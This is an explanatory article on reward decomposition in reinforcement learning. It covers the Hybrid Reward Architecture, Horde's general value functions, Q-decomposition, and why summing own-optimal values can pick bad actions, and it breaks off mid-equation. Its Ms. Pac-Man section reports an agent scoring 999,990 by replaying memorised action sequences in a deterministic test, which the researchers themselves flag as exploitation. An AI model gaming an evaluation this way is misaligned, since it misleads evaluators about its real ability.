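# Reward decomposition in deep reinforcement learning: the Hybrid Reward Architecture, RD2 and the trade-off between objectives

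## What does it mean to split a reward into components?

Reward decomposition is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. The reward is often a sum of parts that reflect different aims. A simulated walking robot, for example, might gain points for moving forward and lose points for falling over or driving its motors hard. Usually the program receives only the sum. Reward decomposition keeps the parts separate and has the program learn a prediction for each one, so that a person can look at the parts and perhaps change how much each counts.

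*Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces reward decomposition from early "modular" agents to two methods that applied it to deep neural networks. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues relied on people to supply the reward components. In *RD2* (2020), Lin, Yang and colleagues proposed an agent that infers the components from the total reward.

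### States, rewards and Q-values

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, for example a robot that delivers parcels, and everything it deals with is called the environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, such as the robot's position and the traffic nearby. It picks one of the available actions, such as turning left or waiting, and then receives the next state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, written $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action in every state.

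A good agent does well over the long run, not just on the next step. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.8$, ten points count as 10 if they arrive on this step, 8 on the next, and 6.4 on the one after that. A discount factor near 0 gives future rewards little weight, while with one near 1, even distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

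The Q-value of an action is the return the agent can expect from it:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[G \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards, averaged over all random outcomes. The superscript $\pi$ is there because a Q-value always depends on the policy. For example, the same left turn at the same junction is worth less to a robot that drives badly afterwards.

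If an agent knew the Q-values of the best possible policy, it could act perfectly by picking the action with the highest number in each state. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates those values from experience. After each step the algorithm computes a target,

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best-looking action in the next state $s'$. It then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the target. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best next action has an estimated value of 6 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and an update that goes halfway gives 5.7. The "max" builds in an assumption about the future, namely that the agent will take the best-looking action from the next step on.

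In a small problem, the algorithm can keep one table entry for each pair of state and action, but a video game has far too many states for that. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network called a deep Q-network, or DQN. The network took in the last four frames of the screen, shrunk and converted to grey, and had one output for each action the game allowed, so a single pass gave the Q-values of every available action. Training reduced the squared difference between each output and its Q-learning target, using random samples of past play. The agent beat all earlier methods on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) mentions a 2020 system that succeeded in 57 games.

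The 2013 agent learned about good and bad play from only one number per step, the change in the score. During training, Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 so that they could use the same settings for all the games. They acknowledged that this prevented the agent from distinguishing large rewards from small ones.

### Splitting by source

Many rewards are already sums before the agent receives them. In Lunar Lander, a standard test, the agent must land a spacecraft on a pad. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) lists nine terms in its reward: a bonus for landing, a penalty for crashing, separate fuel penalties for the main and side engines, one term for each leg that touches the ground, and one each for angle, position and speed. The standard software returns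 only the total, so the researchers modified it to return all nine terms. The reward for the video game Dota 2 sums more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth, according to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues). Developers of language-model agents also write rewards as sums. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes one that starts with a score for correctness, adds a bonus for grounding, and subtracts penalties for cost, redundancy and actions taken.

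In symbols, the reward is a weighted sum:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i R_i(s,a)$$

Each $R_i$ is a component, and each $w_i$ is its weight, the number that multiplies the component before the addition. A component can be any function of the state and action, so the form is less restrictive than it looks. Suppose a delivery firm wants to reward speed only while the parcel is intact. That rule multiplies two things instead of adding them, but it fits the formula if "speed while intact" counts as one component. The two aims then share a component, and nobody can separate them by looking at its value.

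The formula doesn't determine which split to use, and van Seijen and colleagues note that every reward has infinitely many. Most people who write components by hand split the reward by purpose. A separate line of research, which includes *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, splits it by sign, with rewards in one channel and punishments in the other.

All of these split the reward by source, but two other operations have similar names. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) splits a return over time, assigning a late reward to the earlier steps that caused it. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026) splits a team's reward among its members, crediting each agent with the gain it adds to the agents already counted. These operations can be combined. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) breaks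 a Q-value down by both component and time step to show when the agent expects each kind of reward.

### Why the Q-value splits too

An agent chooses by Q-values, not by immediate rewards, so a split of the reward would be of little use if it did not carry over. It does, under one condition. Define the component value $Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)$ as the expected discounted sum of component $i$ alone, when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Then, for one fixed policy $\pi$:

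$$
\begin{aligned}
Q^{\pi}(s,a) &= \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \sum_{i} w_i R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \\
&= \sum_{i} w_i\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \\
&= \sum_{i} w_i\, Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line defines the Q-value, and the second substitutes the weighted sum for the reward. The third reorders the additions and uses the rule that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, which holds even when the components are correlated. The last line applies the definition of a component value. The weighted sum of the component values, called the total value, therefore equals the ordinary Q-value exactly. MacGlashan and colleagues prove the result in this general form, and van Seijen and colleagues give the same argument for an agent that moves at random.

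The equation requires one fixed policy $\pi$ because every expectation in the proof averages over the futures that $\pi$ produces. The policy can be random or the best one for the total reward, as long as every component value is computed for that same policy. If each value is instead computed for the policy that is best for its own component, the values average over different futures, and their sum is generally not the Q-value of the best policy for the total reward.

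The proof also requires that every component have the same discount factor and that the total reward be the plain sum of the components. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a broader definition, in which the total may be any function of the components. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, but most functions lack this property, so a reward of that kind can have well-defined components even when its Q-value cannot be split in the same way.

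Splitting the reward requires only a small change to the network. In the recipe that MacGlashan and colleagues give, the part that estimates Q-values has one output, called a head, for each component instead of a single output. Each head learns from its own component's reward, and the agent acts on the weighted sum of the heads. The resulting behaviour is the joint policy, and the equation holds only if every head predicts its component's return under that policy. The true component values are guaranteed to add up to the true total, but the heads produce estimates, which may not be close to the true values.

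### A robot with two routes

Suppose the delivery robot stands at a junction. It earns 10 points for delivering the parcel and loses 20 if it hits something, though the parcel still arrives after a collision. Both reward components have a weight of 1, and the discount factor is 0.8. The short route crosses a busy road and takes one step, with a 20% chance of a collision. The long route takes two steps, with a 5% chance of a collision on the first step and none on the second.

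On the short route, the delivery is worth the full 10 and the risk is worth 0.2 × (−20) = −4. On the long route, the delivery comes a step later, so it is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the risk is worth 0.05 × (−20) = −1.

| | Delivery value | Risk value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| Long route | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| Long minus short | −2 | +3 | +1 |

The robot takes the long route because its total is higher, 7 to 6. An operator who sees only the totals can't tell why it is higher. The bottom row shows that the detour lowers delivery value by 2 points but reduces risk by 3 points.

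Different components can produce the same totals. If roadworks slow the short route, its values might become 7 for delivery and −1 for risk, while the long route stays at 8 and −1. The totals are again 6 and 7, and the robot again takes the long route, but now only because of its higher delivery value. The difference matters to an operator who finds the robot too cautious and wants to lower the weight on risk. In the original case, with a weight $w$ on risk, the short route is worth $10 - 4w$ and the long one $8 - w$, so the robot switches to the short route once $w$ falls below two thirds. In the roadworks case, no weight on risk changes the choice, because both routes have the same risk value.

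Each component's value is still an average, so it doesn't show how likely each outcome is. A risk value of −4 could mean a one-in-five chance of losing 20 points or a certain loss of 4, and an operator might feel very differently about the two.

### Three promises

Researchers have claimed that decomposing a reward will help agents learn faster, let people inspect an agent's choices, and let people adjust its objectives. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

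Splitting a reward may speed up learning because each component can be simpler than the total. The robot's risk might depend mostly on traffic and its delivery value mostly on distance, whereas the total depends on both. Van Seijen and colleagues argue that a component is easier for a network to learn when it depends on only a few features of the state. Lin and colleagues also credit decomposition with better sample efficiency, meaning that the agent needs less experience to reach a given skill. A fair test compares the learning speed of agents with and without decomposition on the same task. Decomposition could also slow learning, because the agent has to learn several predictions instead of one. When MacGlashan and colleagues added component values to soft actor-critic, an established algorithm for continuous control, their simplest version did clearly worse than the original and needed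 two further changes to training to match it.

A reward can also be split to make an agent's choices easier to inspect. Juozapaitis and colleagues give the example of an agent that swerves in a racing game. An observer cannot tell from an ordinary Q-value whether it swerved to get nearer the goal or to avoid a crash. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) proposes drawing the component values of each action as a row of bars. Learning curves cannot show whether such bars help. For them to help, the component values have to be accurate for the policy the agent follows, and people who see the bars have to understand the agent better than people who do not. An agent that learns quickly can still fail this test. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that the Hybrid Reward Architecture can play well while its component values misdescribe its behaviour.

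Decomposition promises adjustable objectives because the weights are outside the component values in the equation. A person can change the weights and recompute the total for the current policy without retraining the heads. At the robot's junction that calculation was exact, because the robot had no decisions left once it had picked a route. Most agents have many decisions left. MacGlashan and colleagues caution that component values describe only the policy the agent has learned, and do not predict what it will do once it has adapted to new weights. In a larger town, for example, a robot with a lower weight on risk might also turn differently at every later junction, and its old component values would describe a route it no longer takes. Testing whether the objectives are adjustable would therefore require changing a weight, letting the agent adapt, and measuring what it then does.

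## How does the Hybrid Reward Architecture work, and what did it achieve?

Van Seijen and colleagues designed the Hybrid Reward Architecture, or HRA, to help agents learn faster. They saw that in some games, the value of an action depends on so many things that a deep Q-network has difficulty representing it compactly. Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game for the Atari 2600 console, has more than 150 objects, and the value of a left turn can depend on most of them. The value of reaching one pellet depends on far fewer. HRA learns many of these simpler values and adds them up to choose an action.

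### One head for each component

The method requires people to decompose the reward into $n$ components. The total reward is the plain sum of these components, where $R_k(s,a,s')$ is the reward from component $k$ when action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. The sum has no separate weights, so a designer who wants one component to count double has to double the component itself. Each component has its own head in the network. The heads can share the lower layers, which turn the input into features, and $\theta$ denotes all the network's parameters.

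After each step, every head receives its own learning target:

$$y_k = R_k(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a';\theta^-)$$

This is the Q-learning target with one component in place of the total reward. The symbol $\theta^-$ stands for an older copy of the parameters, which keeps the targets from shifting at every update. Training reduces the sum of the heads' squared errors, averaged over past steps:

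$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(y_k - Q_k(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\Big]$$

To choose an action, the aggregator adds up the heads' outputs, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum:

$$\arg\max_{a}\,\big[\,Q_1(s,a;\theta) + Q_2(s,a;\theta) + \dots + Q_n(s,a;\theta)\,\big]$$

Suppose an agent collects fruit in a grid and has one head for each place where fruit can appear. When it eats the fruit at place 3, the head for that place gets a reward of 1 and all the others get 0. If the head for place 7 outputs values of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 for the four possible next moves, and the discount factor is 0.9, that head's target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. An ordinary DQN would learn from the same step with a single target based on the total reward.

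The "max" in each head's target uses only that head's estimates, so each head learns the value of its own-optimal policy, the behaviour that would be best if its component were the only reward. The head for place 7, for example, learns what its fruit is worth to an agent that goes straight to place 7. The agent can't follow all of these policies at once, so the action with the highest summed value can be a bad one.

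### Easier learning without a guarantee

Van Seijen and colleagues accept that risk because they want values that are easy to learn. They note that earlier work on reward decomposition looked for methods that still reach the best possible behaviour, but argue that an agent can often act well on the wrong values, since very different sets of values can lead to the same choices.

A corridor with a piece of fruit at one end illustrates the argument. The fruit is worth 1 point and the discount factor is 0.9. For an agent that walks straight to the fruit, the cells one, two and three steps away are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81. For an agent that steps left or right at random, and stays put when it steps into the wall behind the third cell, the same cells are worth about 0.74, 0.52 and 0.43. Both sets of values rise towards the fruit, so an agent that always steps to the more valuable neighbouring cell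 walks straight to the fruit using either set.

The paper calls a training target "consistent" if acting on it gives the best policy for the full reward, and "semi-consistent" if it gives a good but suboptimal policy. The sum of the optimal values for each separate reward component is generally not consistent.

HRA can also use a second target, in which every head evaluates an agent that moves at random. The average over all actions replaces the maximum:

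$$y_k = R_k(s,a,s') + \gamma \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{a'} Q_k(s',a';\theta^-)$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. For the head at place 7, the average estimate is 0.3, so the target drops from 0.45 to 0.27. All the heads now estimate values for the same policy, random movement, so their true values add up exactly. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) note in *Horde* that an agent that always picks the highest-valued action under a policy's true values does at least as well as that policy, but this guarantees little when the policy is random movement. Van Seijen and colleagues were surprised to find that the target still produced good behaviour in many navigation tasks.

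### The debt to Horde

The idea of training many value functions in parallel on one stream of experience comes from Horde, a system that Sutton and colleagues built for a mobile robot. They wanted the robot to gather knowledge about its world in the form of predictions, such as whether it would soon bump into something if it kept moving. They noticed that a Q-value is a prediction of future reward, and that the same mathematics works for predicting other things.

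The result is the general value function, or GVF. Four choices define it: a policy $\pi$, a signal $r$ to add up, a rule $\gamma$ for when to stop, and a final payment $z$ on stopping. In Horde, $\gamma$ depends on the state, and $1-\gamma(s)$ is the probability of stopping on arrival in state $s$. The GVF is the expected total:

$$q(s,a;\pi,\gamma,r,z) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} r(S_k) + z(S_T) \,\Big|\, S_t = s,\ A_t = a,\ \pi,\ \gamma\Big]$$

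where $T$ is the step on which the count stops. To predict how many more moves a game will last, for example, set $r$ to 1 on every step and $z$ to 0. None of the four choices needs to have anything to do with the robot's actual task.

Horde gives each GVF to a small independent learner called a demon. All the demons learn at once from whatever the robot does. This requires off-policy learning, in which a learner learns about one policy from experience that another policy produced. A control demon learns about the policy that is best for its own signal, and a prediction demon learns about a fixed policy. HRA's two targets correspond closely to these two kinds of demon.

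Horde makes predictions to build general knowledge, while HRA's heads predict parts of one task's reward, and the agent uses their sum to act. In the reviews that the machine-learning conference NIPS (2017) published alongside the HRA paper, one reviewer attributed its novelty to this difference, specifically to how HRA generates the reward functions and combines them into behaviour.

### Collecting fruit in a grid

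Van Seijen and colleagues first tested HRA on a small task in which an agent eats fruit on a 10 by 10 grid. Each episode starts with fruit in 5 of 10 possible locations, chosen at random, and the agent in a random cell. The agent earns 1 point for each piece it eats, and the episode ends when it has eaten all five or after 300 steps.

HRA and DQN used the same network. It had 110 inputs for the agent's position and the presence of fruit in each place, a hidden layer of 250 units, and 10 heads with one output for each of the four moves. A last layer with fixed connections added up the heads. The only difference was that DQN compared the final sum with a target for the total reward, whereas HRA compared each head with a target for its own fruit. The researchers tried both the best-policy and the random-policy target for each method, tuned the step size and discount factor separately, and compared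 the best versions.

HRA did clearly better than DQN. It worked best with the random-policy target, while DQN worked best with its usual target. The set-up probably suited the random-policy target because all the training experience came from an agent that moved at random, which was the policy the heads were evaluating.

The researchers then added task knowledge to HRA in three stages. In the first, each head received only the agent's position and whether its own fruit was present. In the second, they also set each head's value to zero once its fruit was gone. In the third, they replaced the fruit values with GVFs for reaching each of the 10 places. These GVFs can learn even while a place is empty. Each head copied the GVF for its place if there was fruit there, and otherwise output zero.

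The added knowledge greatly improved HRA again, but DQN got worse when the researchers gave it the network from the first stage. This is probably because the best route around five pieces of fruit depends on where all of them are, and the restricted network can only add up ten numbers that each depend on one place. The restriction doesn't harm HRA, because the value of one piece of fruit to a random walker, or to an agent that seeks only that piece, doesn't depend on the other pieces.

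The second stage brought a big improvement because the hidden layer was no longer needed. With the empty places handled, each head needed only the agent's cell as input, so the researchers could remove the layer and make each head an exact table with one entry per cell and move. Part of HRA's improvement on this task therefore came from not needing a deep network.

### Ms. Pac-Man

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze while four ghosts give chase. The player loses a life by touching a normal ghost. A power pellet briefly turns the ghosts blue, and the player can then eat them for extra points. Bonus fruit appears twice per level. The game has four mazes.

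Van Seijen and colleagues trained HRA on extracted object positions rather than the raw screen. They placed each object's position on one of 11 grids: one for Ms. Pac-Man, one for each ghost, one for each blue ghost, one for the fruit and one for all the pellets. They gave every pellet, fruit, ghost and blue ghost its own component. They also added a 1,000-point penalty for touching a ghost, which the game's own score doesn't include.

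The agent learned a GVF for each position it discovered in each maze, rather than having the heads learn these components directly. Each GVF measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how readily an agent moving at random would reach that position. A maze has about 400 positions, and the agent ended up with close to 1,800 GVFs, each small enough to store as a table. To value an object, HRA looked up the GVF for the object's current position and multiplied it by a number the researchers had set by hand: 10 for a pellet, 50 for a power pellet, 200 for a fruit, 1,000 for a blue ghost and −1,000 for a normal ghost. Some of these multipliers are only rough, since fruit is worth between 100 and 5,000 points in the game and blue ghosts between 200 and 1,600.

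Two extra heads made the agent explore. One produced random values during the first 50 steps of each game, because the agent otherwise tended to repeat the same bad route. The other added a bonus for actions the agent had rarely tried. In the final version, the researchers also put all the point-scoring heads on a common scale and reduced the ghost penalty to match.

For comparison, the researchers trained two versions of A3C, an established deep reinforcement learning method. One learned from the screen's pixels and the other from object grids like HRA's. A3C trained on 800 million frames of play, and HRA on about 150 million.

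| | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| A3C, pixels | 2,168 | 626 |
| A3C, object grids | 2,423 | 589 |
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |

The table has two columns because the software that runs the games is deterministic, so the same actions from the same starting point always produce the same game. An agent could do well by repeating one lucky sequence of actions, so researchers vary the start. In one common method, the agent does nothing for a random number of steps before it takes control. This has no effect in Ms. Pac-Man, because the game opens with a pause longer than the longest wait. Van Seijen and colleagues therefore call this condition a fixed start. For a random start, the tester picks a random point in a recorded human game, and the agent plays on from there.

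Random starts are the better test, and HRA lost only about 6% of its score on them, while the pixel version of A3C lost 71%. HRA had evidently learned more than one good opening. But random starts change only the agent's starting situation and keep the same mazes. HRA learned separate tables for each of the four mazes and would have to learn new ones for a fifth.

### The run to 999,990 points

The paper also reports a score of 999,990, the highest the game can display. One more pellet would take the score to a million and reset the counter to zero. The highest human score that van Seijen and colleagues cite is 266,330.

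This agent had an additional head called executive memory. Whenever the agent finished a level without losing a life, this head stored the full sequence of actions. When the same level came up again, the head gave each stored action a value high enough to outweigh every other head, so the agent needed only one such run per level. It reached the maximum score in fewer than 3,000 games.

The replay works because the game is deterministic and the start is fixed. The researchers present the run as exploiting that weakness in the test, and state that this form of memory does not generalise. They left the head out of the agent that scored 25,304 and 23,770. The 999,990 points are therefore evidence that HRA can clear each level at least once, but little evidence of how well it would play a game it hadn't seen before.

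Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, warned that an agent can get high scores on Atari games by memorising a sequence of actions. They recommended "sticky actions", where the software sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one, so a memorised sequence soon goes wrong. Memorised routes still turn up in tests without sticky actions. Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, had a coding agent write programs to play 57 Atari games under these conditions. Its 400-point run in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with long routes and few rewards, was essentially a fixed list of 86 moves.

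### How much of the score came from decomposition?

The A3C controls suggest that HRA's lead does not come from receiving object positions, although most earlier agents learned from pixels. With object grids, A3C's fixed-start score rose by only 255 points and its random-start score fell slightly. Van Seijen and colleagues conclude that Ms. Pac-Man is hard for deep reinforcement learning because its value function is complicated, not because the screen is hard to read.

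The controls rule out preprocessing as the whole explanation, but A3C may have been bad at using the positions. Another kind of learner can make far better use of such data. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the positions, sizes and speeds of the objects in six Atari games and had it write and revise short programs to play them. On three of the six, the programs outscored PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, even after PPO had trained for 20 million steps. Most of the programs needed fewer than 60,000 steps. Ms. Pac-Man was not among the six, so the result doesn't show what such a program would score there.

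HRA also had advantages that the A3C agents lacked, including the multipliers, the exploration heads and the table for each position. The paper describes the ghost penalty only as part of HRA. The tables amount to a learned map of the maze, because a random walker reaches nearby places more easily than distant ones. A programmer could instead write down the true distances, weight closeness by the same hand-set multipliers, and have the program move in the direction with the highest total. The paper doesn't include this comparison, so it is hard to say how many of the 25,304 points came from learning and how many from a good choice of multipliers.

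Splitting the problem by object let HRA use 1,800 small tables instead of one impossibly large one. The object grids allow about $10^{77}$ different states, far too many for any table, but each GVF has only about $10^3$ because it depends only on Ms. Pac-Man's own position and direction. However, the tables contain no information about how objects move, so HRA values a ghost by its current position and does not predict where it will go next.

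The Ms. Pac-Man agent also differs substantially from the architecture in the paper's equations. It had no shared layers or deep network, and each GVF learned how to reach a place instead of learning part of the reward. Van Seijen and colleagues say they could have used a network for each GVF, but that on problems this small a network "hurts more than it helps". The paper's best evidence for the deep version is therefore the first comparison in the fruit task, where HRA and DQN had the same network.

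Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions*, later ran the deep version of HRA on screen images from six Atari games, including Ms. Pac-Man. They split each game's score by the event that earned it, such as eating a ghost or eating a pellet. Their own method also learns separate components, but predicts the whole range of possible returns and how the components vary together. It matched or beat HRA on all six games. On several of them it did no better than MMDQN, which predicts the range of the total return without splitting the reward, so HRA had no advantage there over an agent without decomposition. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because MMDQN also differs from HRA in predicting a range of returns rather than only the average. Still, it gives little reason to expect that splitting the reward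 would by itself produce a tenfold lead like the one over A3C in 2017.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that separate heads might help because each one gives the shared layers an extra training signal about what makes up the reward, which could lead the network to better features. That could have helped in the fruit task, but it can't explain the Ms. Pac-Man score, because the agent there used tables, which have no features to improve.

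### Atari results since 2017

General-purpose agents have since caught up with HRA's score without being given object positions. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) lists Ms. Pac-Man scores after 200 million frames with sticky actions. Two agents that learn from the screen, DreamerV3 and MEME, scored 24,079 and 25,155. The paper's own agent, which can train on a single desktop computer within a day, scored 12,923. An exact comparison with HRA is impossible because the starting rules differ. The paper also uses a human benchmark of 6,952 points, less than half the figure in the HRA paper, so whether an agent counts as "above human" depends partly on which human score is used.

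Recent work also puts more emphasis on agents that need no adjustment for each game. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, which uses the same settings for every game. On ten of the hardest Atari games, it has the best results of any agent that learns from a single stream of play. Like HRA, Wayfarer trains many heads on separate rewards, but it generates those rewards itself from the way the screen changes as it plays. Each head learns a skill, such as crossing a room, that the agent can use for several steps at a time, whereas in HRA every head contributes to the choice of every action.

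## Why can adding up the components' values pick a bad action?

Each of HRA's heads learns the values of the policy that is optimal for its own reward component, but the agent can't follow all these policies at once. The sum can therefore be highest for an action that earns no reward, even when each head's values are accurate for its own policy.

In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Laroche, Fatemi and two colleagues worked out when this happens. All four also worked on HRA. They compared three assumptions about the agent's future behaviour and found a drawback in each.

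### Three assumptions about the next action

The assumptions differ only in how a head's learning target estimates what its component will bring from the next state $s'$ onwards.

| Assumed future behaviour | Name in the paper | Estimate for component $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Own-optimal policy | Egocentric | $\max_{a'} Q_k(s',a')$ |
| Random policy | Agnostic | The average of $Q_k(s',a')$ over all actions $a'$ |
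| Joint policy | Empathic | $Q_k(s',a^*)$, where $a^*$ is the action with the highest total value in $s'$ |

Suppose a delivery robot also earns points for recharging its battery. In the next state it can turn left towards the customer or right towards the charger. The delivery head has values of 10 for left and 2 for right, and the charging head has 0 for left and 6 for right. The totals are 10 for left and 8 for right, so the robot will turn left.

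With the own-optimal assumption, each head uses its highest value, 10 for delivery and 6 for charging. The sum is 16 points, but neither turn is worth that much. With the random assumption, the heads use their averages, 6 and 3, and the sum of 9 is correct for a robot that tosses a coin at the junction. With the joint assumption, both heads use their value for turning left, 10 and 0, and the sum of 10 is correct because the robot will turn left.

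### Q-decomposition

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) had already shown that the choice of assumption matters. Its agent consists of several subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. Each subagent reports a Q-value for every action, and a central arbitrator picks the action with the highest sum. The whole agent reaches the best possible policy for the total reward if the subagents learn with the Sarsa algorithm, but generally not if they use Q-learning.

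Sarsa is named for the state, action, reward, next state and next action used in each update. Its target is $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the agent takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value. For an agent with a single Q-function, the two targets differ only when the agent explores by taking a different action from the highest-valued one. For an agent with many heads, they differ far more often, because the action with the highest value under one head may not be the one the agent takes.

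Laroche and colleagues show why a shared next action gives the right total. Let $a^*$ be the action with the highest total value in $s'$, and let $\alpha$ be the step size, the fraction of the way that each update moves the old estimate towards the target. Each head's update is

$$Q_k(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_k(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[R_k + \gamma\, Q_k(s',a^*)\big].$$

Multiplying each line by its weight $w_k$ and adding them up gives an update for the total value $Q$:

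$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a^*)\big].$$

Since $a^*$ has the highest total in $s'$, the last term equals $\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. This is ordinary Q-learning on the total reward. Together, the heads make the same updates as a single Q-function, and their separate values also show how much each reward component contributes to the total.

The argument holds only if every head uses the same discount factor and step size and receives the full state. According to Laroche and colleagues, Russell and Zimdars's analysis doesn't cover heads that receive only part of the state. But Russell and Zimdars report that subagents can sometimes work with much smaller state and action spaces, so the full state isn't always necessary in practice.

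In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Simpkins and Isbell write that Russell and Zimdars also require the components' rewards to be on comparable scales. Simpkins and Isbell tested this condition with a simulated rabbit that looks for food and avoids a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf component's rewards by ten, a Sarsa agent of this kind settled at a lower score. This is consistent with the derivation, because the updates still aim at the best policy for the sum of the rewards, but the new sum no longer matched the scoring rule, which hadn't changed.

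Sprague and Ballard (2003), in *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)*, proposed an algorithm that Simpkins and Isbell describe as equivalent to Q-decomposition. Sprague and Ballard warned that policies optimised separately may not perform well when merged.

### Swapping the maximum and the sum

The error in own-optimal values comes from the order of two operations. Adding up the heads' targets, with positive weights, gives

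$$
\begin{aligned}
\sum_k w_k Q_k(s,a) &= \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \sum_k w_k \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a')\Big] \\
&\ge \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} \sum_k w_k Q_k(s',a')\Big].
\end{aligned}
$$

In the first line, each head takes its own maximum over next actions, and the agent then adds the results. In the second, the agent adds the heads' values first and then takes one maximum, so all the heads have to use the same next action. The first line's result is never smaller than the second's, and it is larger whenever no single next action is best for every head. At the robot's junction, the sum of the maximums is 16 and the maximum of the sums is 10.

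The best policy's Q-values satisfy the second line as an equation, so own-optimal heads add up to at least the true optimal value, and often to more. This error can change the ranking of actions because it depends on how much the heads' best next steps differ, which varies from action to action. An action that postpones a conflict between two components gets credit for both, so it can rank above a better action that settles the conflict and gets credit for only one.

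### An agent that waits forever

Laroche and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can go to goal 1, go to goal 2 or stay where it is. Reaching either goal ends the episode. Suppose each goal is worth 1 point and the discount factor is 0.9.

If the agent goes to goal 1, the head for goal 1 predicts 1 point and the head for goal 2 predicts 0, because the episode ends. The total is 1, and it is the same for going to goal 2. If the agent stays, the head for goal 1 predicts 0.9, since the best policy for goal 1 alone would go there on the next step. The head for goal 2 also predicts 0.9, for a total of 1.8, so the agent stays. It faces the same choice with the same values at every step, so it stays forever and earns nothing.

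The other two assumptions don't lead to this result. The table gives the values under all three assumptions, with the joint policy choosing goal 1 when the goals tie.

| Assumption | Staying, head 1 | Staying, head 2 | Staying, total | Going to a goal, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-optimal | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 1 |
| Random | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Joint | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |

The joint value of 0.90 for staying is the true one, because an agent that waits one step can still collect only one goal.

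Laroche and colleagues compare the stuck agent to Buridan's ass, the equally hungry and thirsty donkey in a philosophical puzzle that dies because it can't choose between food and water. Breaking ties at random would save the donkey but not the agent, because staying has a strictly higher total than going to either goal. With rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the agent stays whenever $\gamma(r_1 + r_2)$ is greater than both $r_1$ and $r_2$, so the goals don't have to be equally good. If goal 1 is worth 1 point and goal 2 only 0.2, staying scores 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. That is more than the 1 point for goal 1, so the agent stays, even though it can never collect that total.

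### Walking into a wall

The same thing can happen in a maze where no episode ends early and the agent could collect everything. In another of the paper's examples, an agent stands with a wall to its south and a piece of fruit two moves away in each of the other three directions. Each piece is worth 1 point. Walking into the wall leaves the agent where it is.

A piece of fruit that the agent reaches on its second move is worth $\gamma$ now. If the agent walks into the wall, all three pieces are still two moves away, and the total is $3\gamma^2$. If it moves north, the northern piece is one move away, but the other two are now three moves away, because the agent can't move diagonally. The total is $\gamma + 2\gamma^3$. The wall has the higher total whenever

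$$3\gamma^2 > \gamma + 2\gamma^3,$$

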